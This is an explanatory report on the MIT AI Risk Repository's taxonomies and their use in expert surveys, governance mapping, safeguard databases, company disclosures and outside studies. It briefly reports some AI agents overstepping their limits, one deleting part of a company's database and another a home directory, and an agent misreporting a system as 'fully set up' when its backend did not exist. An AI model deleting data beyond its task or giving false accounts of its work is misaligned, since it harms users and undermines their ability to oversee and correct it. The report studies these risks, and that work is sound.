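Saeri and colleagues used only the Domain Taxonomy. They asked no questions about entity, intent or timing.

Timing would probably have added little, because most of the catastrophes experts had in mind would presumably happen after deployment. Entity and intent would have been more useful. After estimating the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, each expert could have divided that estimate between attacks people intended and everything else, such as accidents and AI systems acting against their operators' wishes.

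Suppose the experts had attributed 12 of the 21.5 points to deliberate human attacks, all with weapons or malicious software. Those 12 points would already be part of the 21.0 for weapons and cyberattacks. Only the other 9.5 points could add to that total, so the chance of at least one catastrophe from the pair would be at most 30.5 percent instead of 42.5.

Information about intent could also have clarified the result for false information. The subdomain covers only inadvertent falsehoods, but one expert's comment on it was about scams, and another's was about falsehoods that keep fascist governments in power. The press release lists "sophisticated false information" among the top five, which also sounds more like deliberate disinformation. Nobody can tell how much of the 12.8 percent refers to unintentional errors by chatbots, so using the figure to argue for more accurate models would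 be risky.

Asking about an AI system's intent would have been harder, because the experts disagreed about whether AI systems have goals. One counted a coding agent that deleted part of a company's database as an AI pursuing its own goal, while others thought this risk implausible with current designs. Asking whether any person had meant the harm to happen would have avoided this dispute.

The causal facets can't remove every overlap. "Competitive dynamics" and "governance failure" describe conditions that make other risks worse, so a catastrophe may still fit both one of them and the risk it leads to. It would be more direct to ask each expert for the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030, and then to divide that chance among combinations of causes. This would produce the total that the study lacks, but it would also require experts to think about AI as a whole, including subdomains they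 don't know well.

### Criticisms and replies

The panel may be more worried about AI than other experts are. Some participants nominated themselves, and only 163 of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track completed the survey. About 79 percent of those who gave a region were from North America or Europe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. They chose specialists because they thought generalists would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart.

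They also note that their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms. That is only weak support, since 2 percent is within an order of magnitude of 20 percent. Forecasting tournaments gave far lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030, but one set its threshold at 800 million deaths instead of 1 million, so the gap alone doesn't show that the panel was too pessimistic.

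Another criticism is that the categories are broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both national programmes for autonomous weapons and individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. Saeri and colleagues reply that narrower categories would have made a three-round survey too much work for the experts, who already had to rate actors and sectors as well as two scenarios. This is a fair reason for using 24 categories, but their breadth weakens the headline finding that 18 of them reached 10 percent. If the team had split weapons and cyberattacks into three categories with a 7 percent chance each, none would have reached the threshold, although the danger would be the same.

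The financial threshold causes a different problem. The team first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot with six experts, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, and one expert asked where to put a loss in that range. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap but decided that the added precision of a sixth level would not justify the extra work. They also note that small changes to the levels could move some risks across the 10 percent line.

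It was also unclear whether ordinary losses could add up to a catastrophe. Several experts treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic, presumably because it comes to $100 billion over five years, and one of them wrote that AI-enabled scams already exceed that rate. On that reading, a catastrophe from fraud is almost certain even without a single large disaster. An expert who imagines one enormous fraud might think a catastrophe very unlikely, and the average of the two answers would represent neither view.

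Another expert objected that the threshold doesn't account for benefits. A million software engineers who each earn $100,000 would lose $100 billion if they spent a year out of work, which is on the border of catastrophe even if society becomes richer. Someone else asked whether to count all the harm involving AI or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. Vasco Grilo raised a similar point in a comment on *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post by Slattery (2026) announcing the study, asking how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would barely change, the experts may have given AI high scores because people are starting to use it in nearly everything, and not because it makes catastrophes more likely. A second set of estimates for a world without further AI progress would help distinguish these explanations.

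## Sorting laws and safeguards by the repository's risk categories

The MIT team has also used its risk categories to sort laws, safeguards and companies' public statements. The team had to change the tagging rules for laws, because a law often deals with several risks at once. It also had to add new facets for safeguards, because they aren't risks.

### A thousand documents, mostly American

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* takes its documents from AGORA, an archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar texts that CSET maintains. According to *Introducing AGORA*, the archive held several hundred documents at its launch in July 2024. The map uses a snapshot from 23 March 2026, which has more than 1,000. AGORA accepts only documents that deal directly and substantively with AI. Most come from the United States, chiefly the federal government.

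A language model rates each document's coverage of each of the 24 subdomains as none, minimal or good. It also assesses which industry sectors and which of six stages in an AI system's life, from planning and design to operation and monitoring, the document covers. Further tags record the actors concerned (such as developers or deployers), the document's legislative status, and any of ten technical terms that define its scope.

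A state bill might, for example, ban voice cloning without the speaker's consent and mention in its preamble criminals who use clones to rob bank customers. The model might rate the bill "good" on privacy and "minimal" on fraud, but the repository's coders would have had to choose one of the two categories.

CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes how Simon Mylius and colleagues tested the method. They compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran it on more than 950 documents. Six documents is a very small sample, even though it can yield 144 ratings of risk coverage (6 × 24), because a model that misunderstands a document's purpose will probably get several of that document's ratings wrong. The best of five models also tends to look better than it is, because part of its lead may be luck on those documents.

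The team has since rewritten the model's instructions, partly to curb overconfident ratings, and cut the scale from five points to three, according to learnbydoingwithsteven's (2026) summary of its April 2026 report, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. A shorter scale makes agreement easier but loses detail. A systematic validation study is still under way, and meanwhile the team uses spot checks to find and correct errors.

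### Which risks the documents cover

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Subdomain* page, the five subdomains covered by the most documents are attacks on AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The five covered by the fewest are AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, power centralization and environmental harm.

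Governance failure may not belong near the top of the ranking. An earlier dashboard by the MIT AI Risk Initiative carried a note that the model handled this subdomain too poorly to support the ranking. The current page still carries a warning that the model over-detects coverage when a text uses governance-related language.

The subdomain covers regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI. This is a distinct topic in a research paper on AI risks, but every AI law is an attempt to regulate AI, so the category describes nearly the whole of a collection of laws. A bill that sets up an office to inspect hospital software responds to weak oversight, but its subject is faulty software. Better instructions could help the model apply one reading of the category consistently, but the team would first have to choose which one.

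The low counts also need careful interpretation because AGORA leaves out laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. For example, competition law bears on power centralization, pollution limits apply to data centres' generators, and copyright law protects artists whose work AI systems imitate. These laws correspond to three of the five least-covered subdomains, so part of the apparent gap may come from their exclusion.

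The sector results have a similar weakness. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Sectors Covered* page, documents most often cover public administration, scientific research, information, and national security. They least often cover accommodation and food, administrative support, and real estate. The initiative concludes that lawmakers have paid less attention to consumer-facing and labour-intensive businesses. But the model relies heavily on explicit sector terms, so it may not count a law on automated hiring as covering hotels, even if the law binds every employer.

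The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Lifecycle Stages* page reports more attention to deployment and monitoring than to data collection, and suggests that regulation should start earlier. That may be good advice, but the counts don't establish it. The model doesn't reliably distinguish deployment from operation and monitoring, and often applies these stages too widely, while the archive lacks general data protection laws.

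Most of the documents are of a legally binding type, but learnbydoingwithsteven reports that only 44 percent of these are in force, while 43 percent are defunct and 12 percent are proposals. The defunct ones presumably include many bills that never passed. Users can filter for enacted documents to check a claim that the law covers a risk.

Even an enacted law may only mention a risk. In *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, Covi Franklin (2026) took a stricter approach, scoring 21 prominent instruments, including the EU AI Act and Anthropic's safety policy, from 0 to 3 on what they mandate. Aspirational language in a preamble received at most a 1. On this scale, the bill on voice cloning could score high on privacy because of its ban, but no more than 1 on fraud.

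### From one list of safeguards to two questions

In November 2026, the MIT team published the AI Risk Mitigation Repository, a database of 2,206 proposed safeguards from 47 frameworks. Its predecessor, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), sorted 831 safeguards from 13 frameworks into a single list of four categories (governance, technical, operational, and transparency and accountability controls) with 23 subcategories.

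Some of these categories, such as "technical", describe how a safeguard works, while others, such as "transparency", describe what it is for. A tool that automatically labels AI-generated images could therefore go under either, which is an example of mixed-principle overlap. The new taxonomy separates the two into core facets called *domain* (what a safeguard aims to achieve) and *instrument* (how it creates change). The labelling tool gets one tag from each.

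According to its *AI Risk Mitigations* page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative screened more than 12,000 records for its database of safeguards and considered 90 more documents after asking 104 experts for suggestions. It kept 47 documents, dated 2018 to 2026, about half of them from 2025. The team grouped the safeguards, revised the categories after feedback from 45 experts, and used a language model to help tag each safeguard on the core taxonomy and four existing ones.

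One safeguard can illustrate all six facets. A voice-cloning service might have to verify a speaker's consent before it clones a voice. The answers below are illustrative and don't use the repository's own category names:

| Facet | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | What does it aim to achieve? | An AI system that is harder to misuse |
| Instrument | How does it create change? | A check built into the product |
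| Actor | Who carries it out? | The company that runs the service |
| Lifecycle stage | When? | Deployment, or operation and monitoring |
| Risk addressed | Which risk does it reduce? | Fraud, or loss of privacy |
| Risk management function | Which stage of managing risk does it support? | Reducing a risk that the company has already identified |

Splitting the old list still leaves two rows with two defensible answers because some categories overlap. The company installs the check at launch and then runs it every day. For the woman with the empty savings account, the check would have protected both her voice and her money.

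The wording of a framework can also change the tags. If the framework recommends that governments require consent checks, the actor is tagged as a government and the instrument as regulation, although a customer of the service would notice no difference.

The team checked the model's tags against human reviewers' judgments. Agreement probably varies by facet, since the team's governance map shows that a language model can confuse neighbouring lifecycle stages. A user who filters by stage therefore needs the agreement figure for the lifecycle stage facet.

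According to the repository, 55 percent of the safeguards are aimed at AI systems. The largest category holds 13.4 percent of the safeguards, so those aimed at AI systems must fall into at least five categories (55 / 13.4 ≈ 4.1). Developers are responsible for about 41 percent of all safeguards and deployers for about 33 percent.

The large share for developers depends partly on which documents the team accepted. It excluded documents about only one sector, one type of AI system or one risk. A hospital association's checklist for buying diagnostic software would probably assign most of the work to hospitals, which are deployers, but the team would have excluded it.

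The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the database shows which safeguards people propose, not which ones organisations use or how well they work. A safeguard may appear in many frameworks because it is effective, because it is cheap, or because authors borrow from one another.

### What large companies acknowledge

A third dataset covers companies' public statements about AI risks. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model coded the relevant passages for the 24 risks, and human reviewers checked all 4,800 classifications (200 companies × 24 risks). This check was much more thorough than any the governance map has had so far.

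Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risks. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62 percent acknowledged none, with a 95 percent interval of 54 to 70. Each sampled company outside the top 100 counts nine times in that estimate, because 100 of them represent 900. One company can therefore noticeably change the figure for a rare risk. For instance, the estimate that 0.9 percent of companies acknowledge competitive dynamics comes from a single company.

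Of the 100 largest companies, 41 percent acknowledged discrimination, more than any other risk. Weapons and cyberattacks followed at 35 percent, then fraud (29 percent), loss of privacy (26 percent) and devaluation of human creativity (25 percent). None acknowledged power centralization or competitive dynamics, which the expert survey had placed among the five most severe risks.

Across 23 risks, the rank correlation between expert-judged severity and acknowledgement was −0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.54 to 0.28, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a weak positive one.

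Weapons and cyberattacks are an apparent exception, since experts rated them as severe and many companies acknowledge them. The subdomain includes both nerve agents and malicious software, so a bank that warns investors about AI-assisted hacking gets the same code as a company worried about biological weapons. If the experts were thinking mainly of weapons that could kill millions, the two datasets match partly because the category is so broad.

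Saeri and colleagues call power centralization, competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities "blind spots". That may be too strong, because a company can recognise a risk and still have no reason to publish it. For example, it has little to gain from telling shareholders that it might become too powerful. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and note that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect harms to others.

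The dataset also lets users compare sectors and roles. For each extra point of sector vulnerability on the experts' five-point scale, the chance that a company acknowledged a risk was 7.4 percentage points higher. Even so, companies in sectors rated "extremely vulnerable" to a risk did not acknowledge it in 77 percent of cases. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the 100 largest companies, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only 2 acknowledged misalignment. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are missing because the sample includes only publicly listed companies.

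The team had hoped to link each company's safeguards to the risks they address, but gave up because companies rarely provided enough detail. Among the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one safeguard but only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three described safeguards without naming any of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues recommend that reporting frameworks ask companies for their risks, their safeguards, and how the two are connected.

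### Comparing the datasets in one place

*Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a website that joins the team's datasets through the Domain Taxonomy. The page on fraud, for example, shows published descriptions of the risk, reported incidents and governance documents together. Users can also run searches as narrow as defunct state regulations on bias, or look for risks that researchers discuss often but that have produced few incidents. The site offers "co-location rather than synthesis", so users have to work out for themselves how the records relate.

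The following comparison shows why that can be difficult. It sets the ten subdomains with the most and least coverage in governance documents beside the company results:

| Subdomain | Coverage in governance documents | Acknowledged by the 100 largest companies |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | Top five | 15% |
| Governance failure | Top five, but unreliable | 7% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Top five | 18% |
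| Loss of privacy | Top five | 26% |
| Lack of transparency | Top five | 19% |
| Environmental harm | Bottom five | 16% |
| Power centralization | Bottom five | 0% |
| Devaluation of human effort | Bottom five | 25% |
| Multi-agent risks | Bottom five | 1% |
| AI welfare | Bottom five | 0% |

Some companies counted in the 25 percent for devaluation may be warning about copyright disputes, because the subdomain includes the reproduction of human creative work. AGORA does not include ordinary copyright law, which governs those disputes, so the figure does not by itself show that businesses take this risk more seriously than lawmakers do.

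Incidents and governance documents are also tagged under different rules, which makes their totals hard to compare. Each incident has only one subdomain, while a governance document can count under all 24. The Dutch benefits scandal counts only as discrimination, but a law passed in response might count under discrimination, privacy and transparency. Someone comparing the totals would then find a privacy law with no corresponding privacy incident. Michaels and colleagues acknowledge the problem with giving each incident a single domain, and they limit which comparisons the site displays.

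Michaels is also exploring a crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of the risk taxonomy to those of the safeguard taxonomy. The mitigation repository's "risk addressed" facet already links individual safeguards to risks, which is more precise because two safeguards in the same category may help against different risks. For example, a test for biased hiring decisions won't show whether a model can help make a pathogen.

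None of these links show how well a safeguard works. The MIT AI Risk Initiative tells AI assistants that use its data to separate safeguards from evidence of their effectiveness. Such evidence has to come from comparing what happens with and without a safeguard. Saeri and colleagues cite an example from climate policy in which researchers measured companies' emissions. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 percent relative to European peers.

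## How outside researchers and organisations use the repository

Slattery and colleagues suggest many uses for the repository. Developers could use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, auditors could build protocols around the seven domains, and companies could show due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant subdomain. Regulators could use the Causal Taxonomy to target their rules, such as by requiring training for risks that people cause and technical standards for risks that AI systems cause. That last idea is weak because whether an entry counts as caused by AI often depends on how its source worded it.

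These proposals are not evidence that anyone follows them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page reports more than 360 citations and 370,000 website users, but these figures don't show what people did with the repository. The best-documented outside uses are two research studies, a set of software tools from IBM, and the tags in the AI Incident Database.

### What developers write about their models

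*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the repository with the risks that developers report on Hugging Face. Developers can publish a model there with a "model card", a document that describes the model and its limits.

In July 2024 the site had 461,181 model cards. Only 64,116 of them (14 percent) had a section on risks, and about 85 percent of those sections contained no real information, mostly because the developer hadn't replaced the template's placeholder text. The remaining 9,668 cards mentioned risks 37,401 times, often in text copied from other cards. The team removed duplicates to produce a catalogue of 2,863 risks.

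The language model GPT-4o extracted the risks and sorted them into MIT's seven domains. It classified each risk three times, and the team kept a domain only if the model assigned it at least twice. The model classified 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database the same way, while the 967 repository entries kept the codes MIT's coders had given them.

| Domain | Developers | Repository | Incidents |
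|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination & toxicity | 44% | About 40% together with AI system safety | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures & limitations | 37% | See above | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious actors & misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy & security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic & environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

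Developers mostly write about bias and technical failures, which they can measure before release, and rarely mention what other people might do with their models. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both neglect malicious use and misinformation.

The gap is large for developers but smaller for researchers, at 17 percent against 22 percent for malicious use. Within that domain, the difference is bigger for fraud and manipulation, which make up 15 percent of the incidents but only about 5 percent of the repository's entries in 2026. This doesn't prove that researchers neglect the subject, because a framework needs only one entry for voice-cloning fraud, while each newsworthy case can become a new incident.

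The team also had the model sort the developers' risks using a version of DeepMind's scheme, which lacks the domain for technical failures that MIT added. The model put more than 62 percent of these risks under "representation and toxicity", because the scheme had no better category for problems such as a program crashing on long texts.

### An outside check on the domain codes

To test its method, the team had GPT-4o classify the repository's own entries, and the results matched MIT's codes 83 percent of the time. This is the closest thing so far to a test with outside coders, which Slattery and colleagues say they haven't done.

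We can roughly correct the figure for chance. If the model used the seven domains in the same proportions as the 2026 repository, it would match about 17.3 percent of the codes by luck, so

κ = (0.83 − 0.173) / (1 − 0.173) = 0.79

This would count as excellent under the guidelines that El Emam and Wieczorek adopted. But it covers only the seven domains, and choosing among 24 subdomains is harder. The team had also refined its instructions to the model until the model's answers matched human labels on a sample of developers' risks. Nobody has published the same comparison for entity, intent and timing, where the definitions leave more to the coder's judgement.

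Rao and colleagues concluded that many of the mismatches between the model's labels and those of MIT's coders weren't errors, because the domains aren't mutually exclusive. One entry warns that AI-generated content can spread falsehoods, discriminate and leak private data. MIT's coders chose discrimination and the model chose misinformation. That is a fair defence of the model, but this mismatch arose more because the entry combines three risks than because the domains overlap. If the entry were split into three, each part would clearly fit one domain.

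### Harms that Reddit users describe

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) drew its categories of AI harm from the public instead of from experts. The team, mostly at Google, collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, covering January 2025 to June 2026. A language model picked out about 575,000 posts on AI harms, reduced them to short phrases such as "API token leaks", and merged similar phrases. It then arranged the 20,000 most common phrases into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The team gave the model no existing taxonomy, although it had presumably seen several in training.

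Two researchers then checked by hand whether the new taxonomy covered each MIT subdomain. Working separately, they agreed on 21 of the 24 (a kappa of 0.79) and settled the rest by discussion.

| Result | Subdomains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 13 | Unfair discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud, overreliance |
| Partly covered | 8 | Cyberattacks and weapons, lack of transparency, multi-agent risks |
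| Missing | 3 | Power centralization, environmental harm, AI welfare |

A risk is "missing" if no category matched it. Some posts did concern these risks, but too few to form a category. Reddit users mostly write about what happens to them, and few people experience the centralization of power as a specific event in their lives.

Some of the partial matches are loose. The researchers matched "competitive dynamics", which covers races between developers or states, to a category on misleading claims and vendor hype, but a company can exaggerate what its product does without being in such a race.

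MIT restricts the false information subdomain to inadvertent falsehoods, but the researchers matched it to deepfake abuse and political disinformation as well as to factual errors by chatbots. Although the subdomain counts as covered either way, the two researchers read carefully with the definition in front of them and still overlooked the condition about intent, so people who skim the list will probably do the same.

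Rowe and colleagues name four harms that they found on Reddit and not in MIT's taxonomy:

- pay algorithms that treat gig workers unfairly
- products that use customers' data to train AI without proper consent
- extra work for staff whose employers adopt AI tools too early
- grief when a company discontinues an AI companion

Most of these categories fall within MIT's subdomains but are more specific. The researchers matched the gig-work category to two MIT subdomains, on unequal performance and on inequality, and the training-data category to the one on the devaluation of human effort. Grief over an AI companion is the strongest case for a new category, because MIT's subdomain on overreliance covers emotional dependence on an AI system but not what happens to a dependent person when the company switches the system off.

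The comparison ran mainly in one direction, as the team didn't count how many of its own 47 subcategories MIT covers. It also used MIT's 24 subdomain descriptions rather than the 1,725 entries beneath them, some of which may mention gig workers.

The posts also show how a familiar category can miss what bothers people. One user found that an AI agent had deleted an entire home directory. Another user's agent repeatedly reported that a system was "fully set up" when its backend didn't exist. According to Rowe and colleagues, most taxonomies treat such cases as extensions of ordinary privacy and security risks, while the users worry about whether they can tell what an agent has done and stop it in time.

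### How IBM matches one taxonomy to another

In *AI Risk Atlas*, Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) describe Risk Atlas Nexus (now AI Atlas Nexus), a tool that links IBM's own list of risks to MIT's taxonomies and several others. One reason they give for building it is that a company that has already sorted its AI systems by one taxonomy won't want to start again when a customer or regulator prefers another. The tool records the links using SSSOM, a general standard for matches between vocabularies, with five kinds of match. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* has examples of these matches, several of which involve the risk list of NIST, the US standards agency.

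| Match | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The two categories are interchangeable | IBM's "impact on the environment" and NIST's "environmental impacts" |
| Close | They are similar enough to swap for some purposes | IBM's "toxic output" and NIST's "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content" |
| Broad | The other category is wider | From IBM's "evasion attack" to NIST's "information security" |
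| Narrow | The other category is narrower | From NIST's "dangerous, violent, or hateful content" to IBM's "harmful code generation" |
| Related | They are connected in some looser way | IBM's "toxic output" and MIT's "exposure to toxic content" |

The kind of match determines what a user can safely do. With an exact match, a company can move its records across automatically. With a broad match, it can count every evasion attack as an information security problem, but not the reverse. With a related match, the company learns only where to look.

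In the published examples, every link between an IBM risk and MIT's taxonomies is labelled only as "related", even where the names are nearly the same. So the crosswalk is better for finding MIT's material on a risk than for converting a company's records into MIT's categories.

MIT's subdomain on toxic content has related matches with 12 categories in three other taxonomies. Eight of them belong to AILuminate, a benchmark that tests how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. AILuminate has separate categories for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violent crime, among others, where MIT has one subdomain. Converting from AILuminate's categories to MIT's therefore loses information. If a company merges its hate and self-harm cases into MIT's subdomain, nobody can separate them again using the MIT code alone. The matches don't show that categories overlap within either taxonomy, since one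 taxonomy may simply divide the same risks more finely.

Links in the other direction are better evidence of overlap. AILuminate's "violent crimes" has related matches with three IBM risks: "dangerous use", "harmful output" and "toxic output". A chatbot that explains how to poison a neighbour could plausibly fall under all three. The person's purpose makes it dangerous use, and the answer's content makes it harmful output. These categories overlap because IBM's list classifies risks by more than one principle. Facets can remove this kind of overlap, but the crosswalk has carried it over from IBM's list.

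Two categories that are both related matches for a third are also not necessarily related to each other. IBM's "toxic output" is related to MIT's toxic content, which is related to AILuminate's "intellectual property", so following two matches takes a user from abusive language to copyright. Some individual matches look doubtful too. The records connect violent crimes with the disclosure of sensitive information, and list at least two pairs of categories as both close and related matches.

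IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* explains that contributors can write matches between taxonomies by hand or get suggestions from a text-similarity search or a language model. It calls human verification essential. Mapping is also ongoing work because the taxonomies change. For example, Bagehorn and colleagues sorted IBM's risks into four groups by origin, while *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) lists five, including one for AI agents.

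### What happens to the causal facets

IBM links the AI risks it lists to MIT's three causal facets as well as to the subdomains. For example, it classifies an evasion attack, in which someone slightly alters an input to fool a model, as human, intentional and post-deployment, and places it in the subdomain on attacks.

However, the software stores each value as if it were a risk. "AI", "Other" and "Post-deployment" are all risks in the database, and "AI" has 17 related IBM risks. Someone who looks up what is related to toxic output gets "Exposure to toxic content" and "Post-deployment" in the same list. A user can still rebuild a causal profile by comparing the lists. For example, only three IBM risks appear under all three of AI, unspecified intent and post-deployment: copyright infringement, impact on the environment and toxic output.

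The environmental record also shows how two groups can interpret the timing facet differently. IBM's description covers emissions and water use from both training and operation, yet the record links it to post-deployment. MIT's coders classified a very similar entry as "Other" because the harm occurs in both periods. A reliability test would need to include cases like this, though one disagreement is not a test in itself.

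There is limited evidence that people rely on the tool. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 5,700 visits to an online demonstration, where users describe a planned system, such as a medical chatbot, and a language model suggests risks from a taxonomy they choose. The demonstration offers nine taxonomies, so the visit count doesn't show how many people chose MIT's. IBM has also tried connecting the tool to one of its main products.

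### Do most users take only the domain list?

It would be natural to expect outsiders to take the list of harms and leave the causal facets behind. The four best-documented cases are evenly split:

| User | Purpose | Domain list | Causal facets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Compare developers, researchers and incidents | Yes | No |
| Rowe and colleagues | Check a taxonomy built from Reddit posts | Yes | No |
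| IBM | Connect several taxonomies | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Tag incidents | Yes | Yes |

The two studies used only the domain list, which was enough to examine which harms people talk about. The two databases also kept the causal facets because they serve users with many different questions. Four cases are too few to establish what most users do.

Rao and colleagues might have learned more if they had also classified by entity and intent. Their main finding is about deliberate misuse, but they could count it only through the malicious actors domain, which leaves out deliberate attacks on AI systems and deliberate theft of private data.

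The record is less detailed for companies. Ian Eisenberg of Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, says in a testimonial for the MIT AI Risk Initiative that the repository gave the company "a structured starting point" for its own risk taxonomy. The resulting framework connects more than 80 risk scenarios with over 100 controls. Eisenberg doesn't specify which of the repository's two taxonomies the company used. A vice president at the defence contractor Leidos calls the repository a "key anchor" in his governance work but doesn't describe that work. The initiative chose these statements for its own website, so they can't show how typical such uses are.

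The initiative also lists talks at NIST and the US Securities and Exchange Commission, though hosting a talk doesn't necessarily mean an agency has adopted anything. Gipiškis and colleagues describe both taxonomies in their catalogue of risks and safeguards for standards writers, but built their own categories. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* also describes both and gives the total of 1,725 risks. In *Naming the unseen*, an article for privacy professionals, Previtali and Furtado recommend the repository as a "meta-framework" that brings order to competing lists. These three works cite the repository, and a citation count would not distinguish them from IBM's database.

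### Changed names and published criticism

Details of the taxonomies change as people pass them on. Rowe and colleagues introduce the MIT and DeepMind schemes together and list seven domains, calling the last "Systemic and Existential Risks". DeepMind's scheme has only six areas, so this must be MIT's seventh domain, "AI system safety, failures & limitations". The new name suggests catastrophes, but the domain also covers ordinary malfunctions, such as a program giving unreliable answers. A reader who knows only the introduction could easily look for these under the wrong domain. The researchers' counts are unaffected because their detailed comparison uses a nearly correct name.

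Rao and colleagues mistakenly credit Yampolskiy with a classification by entity, intent and timing. The MIT team derived those facets from his grid.

Their criticism of the repository's contents is more substantial. They found no standard format for describing a risk. Many repository entries are long narratives that mix a failure with its ethical and legal consequences, while model cards contain fragments such as "outputs realistic faces". They want every description to state at least the situation in which harm could occur. The MIT team can't easily apply this rule to existing entries, because it copies each framework's wording so that users can check the source. It could add a separate field for the situation and leave the quotation unchanged.

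Gipiškis and colleagues, who objected to the mixture of causes and effects in the Domain Taxonomy, also treat what MIT calls "risks" as equivalent to their own "risk sources". The difference between a risk and its source matters to anyone writing a standard. A security flaw, for example, is a source of risk that can lead to theft, blackmail or no harm. Someone who estimates a probability for each entry needs to know whether the entry describes the source or the outcome.

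Rowe and colleagues argue that taxonomies of this type are slow because they rely on experts and literature reviews, and that they may miss harms users are already describing in their own words. The Reddit team processed 18 months of posts for about $3,500 in computing costs. Slattery and colleagues call the repository a living database and have added frameworks several times since its release. This answers part of the objection, but a new harm still has to appear in a published framework before it can enter the database.

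The Reddit taxonomy was quick to produce, but it has no category for power centralization or environmental harm, and Rowe and colleagues present their method as a complement to expert work. Neither source represents the world's population. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American, and the MIT team excluded documents in languages other than English because it lacked the resources to find and translate them.
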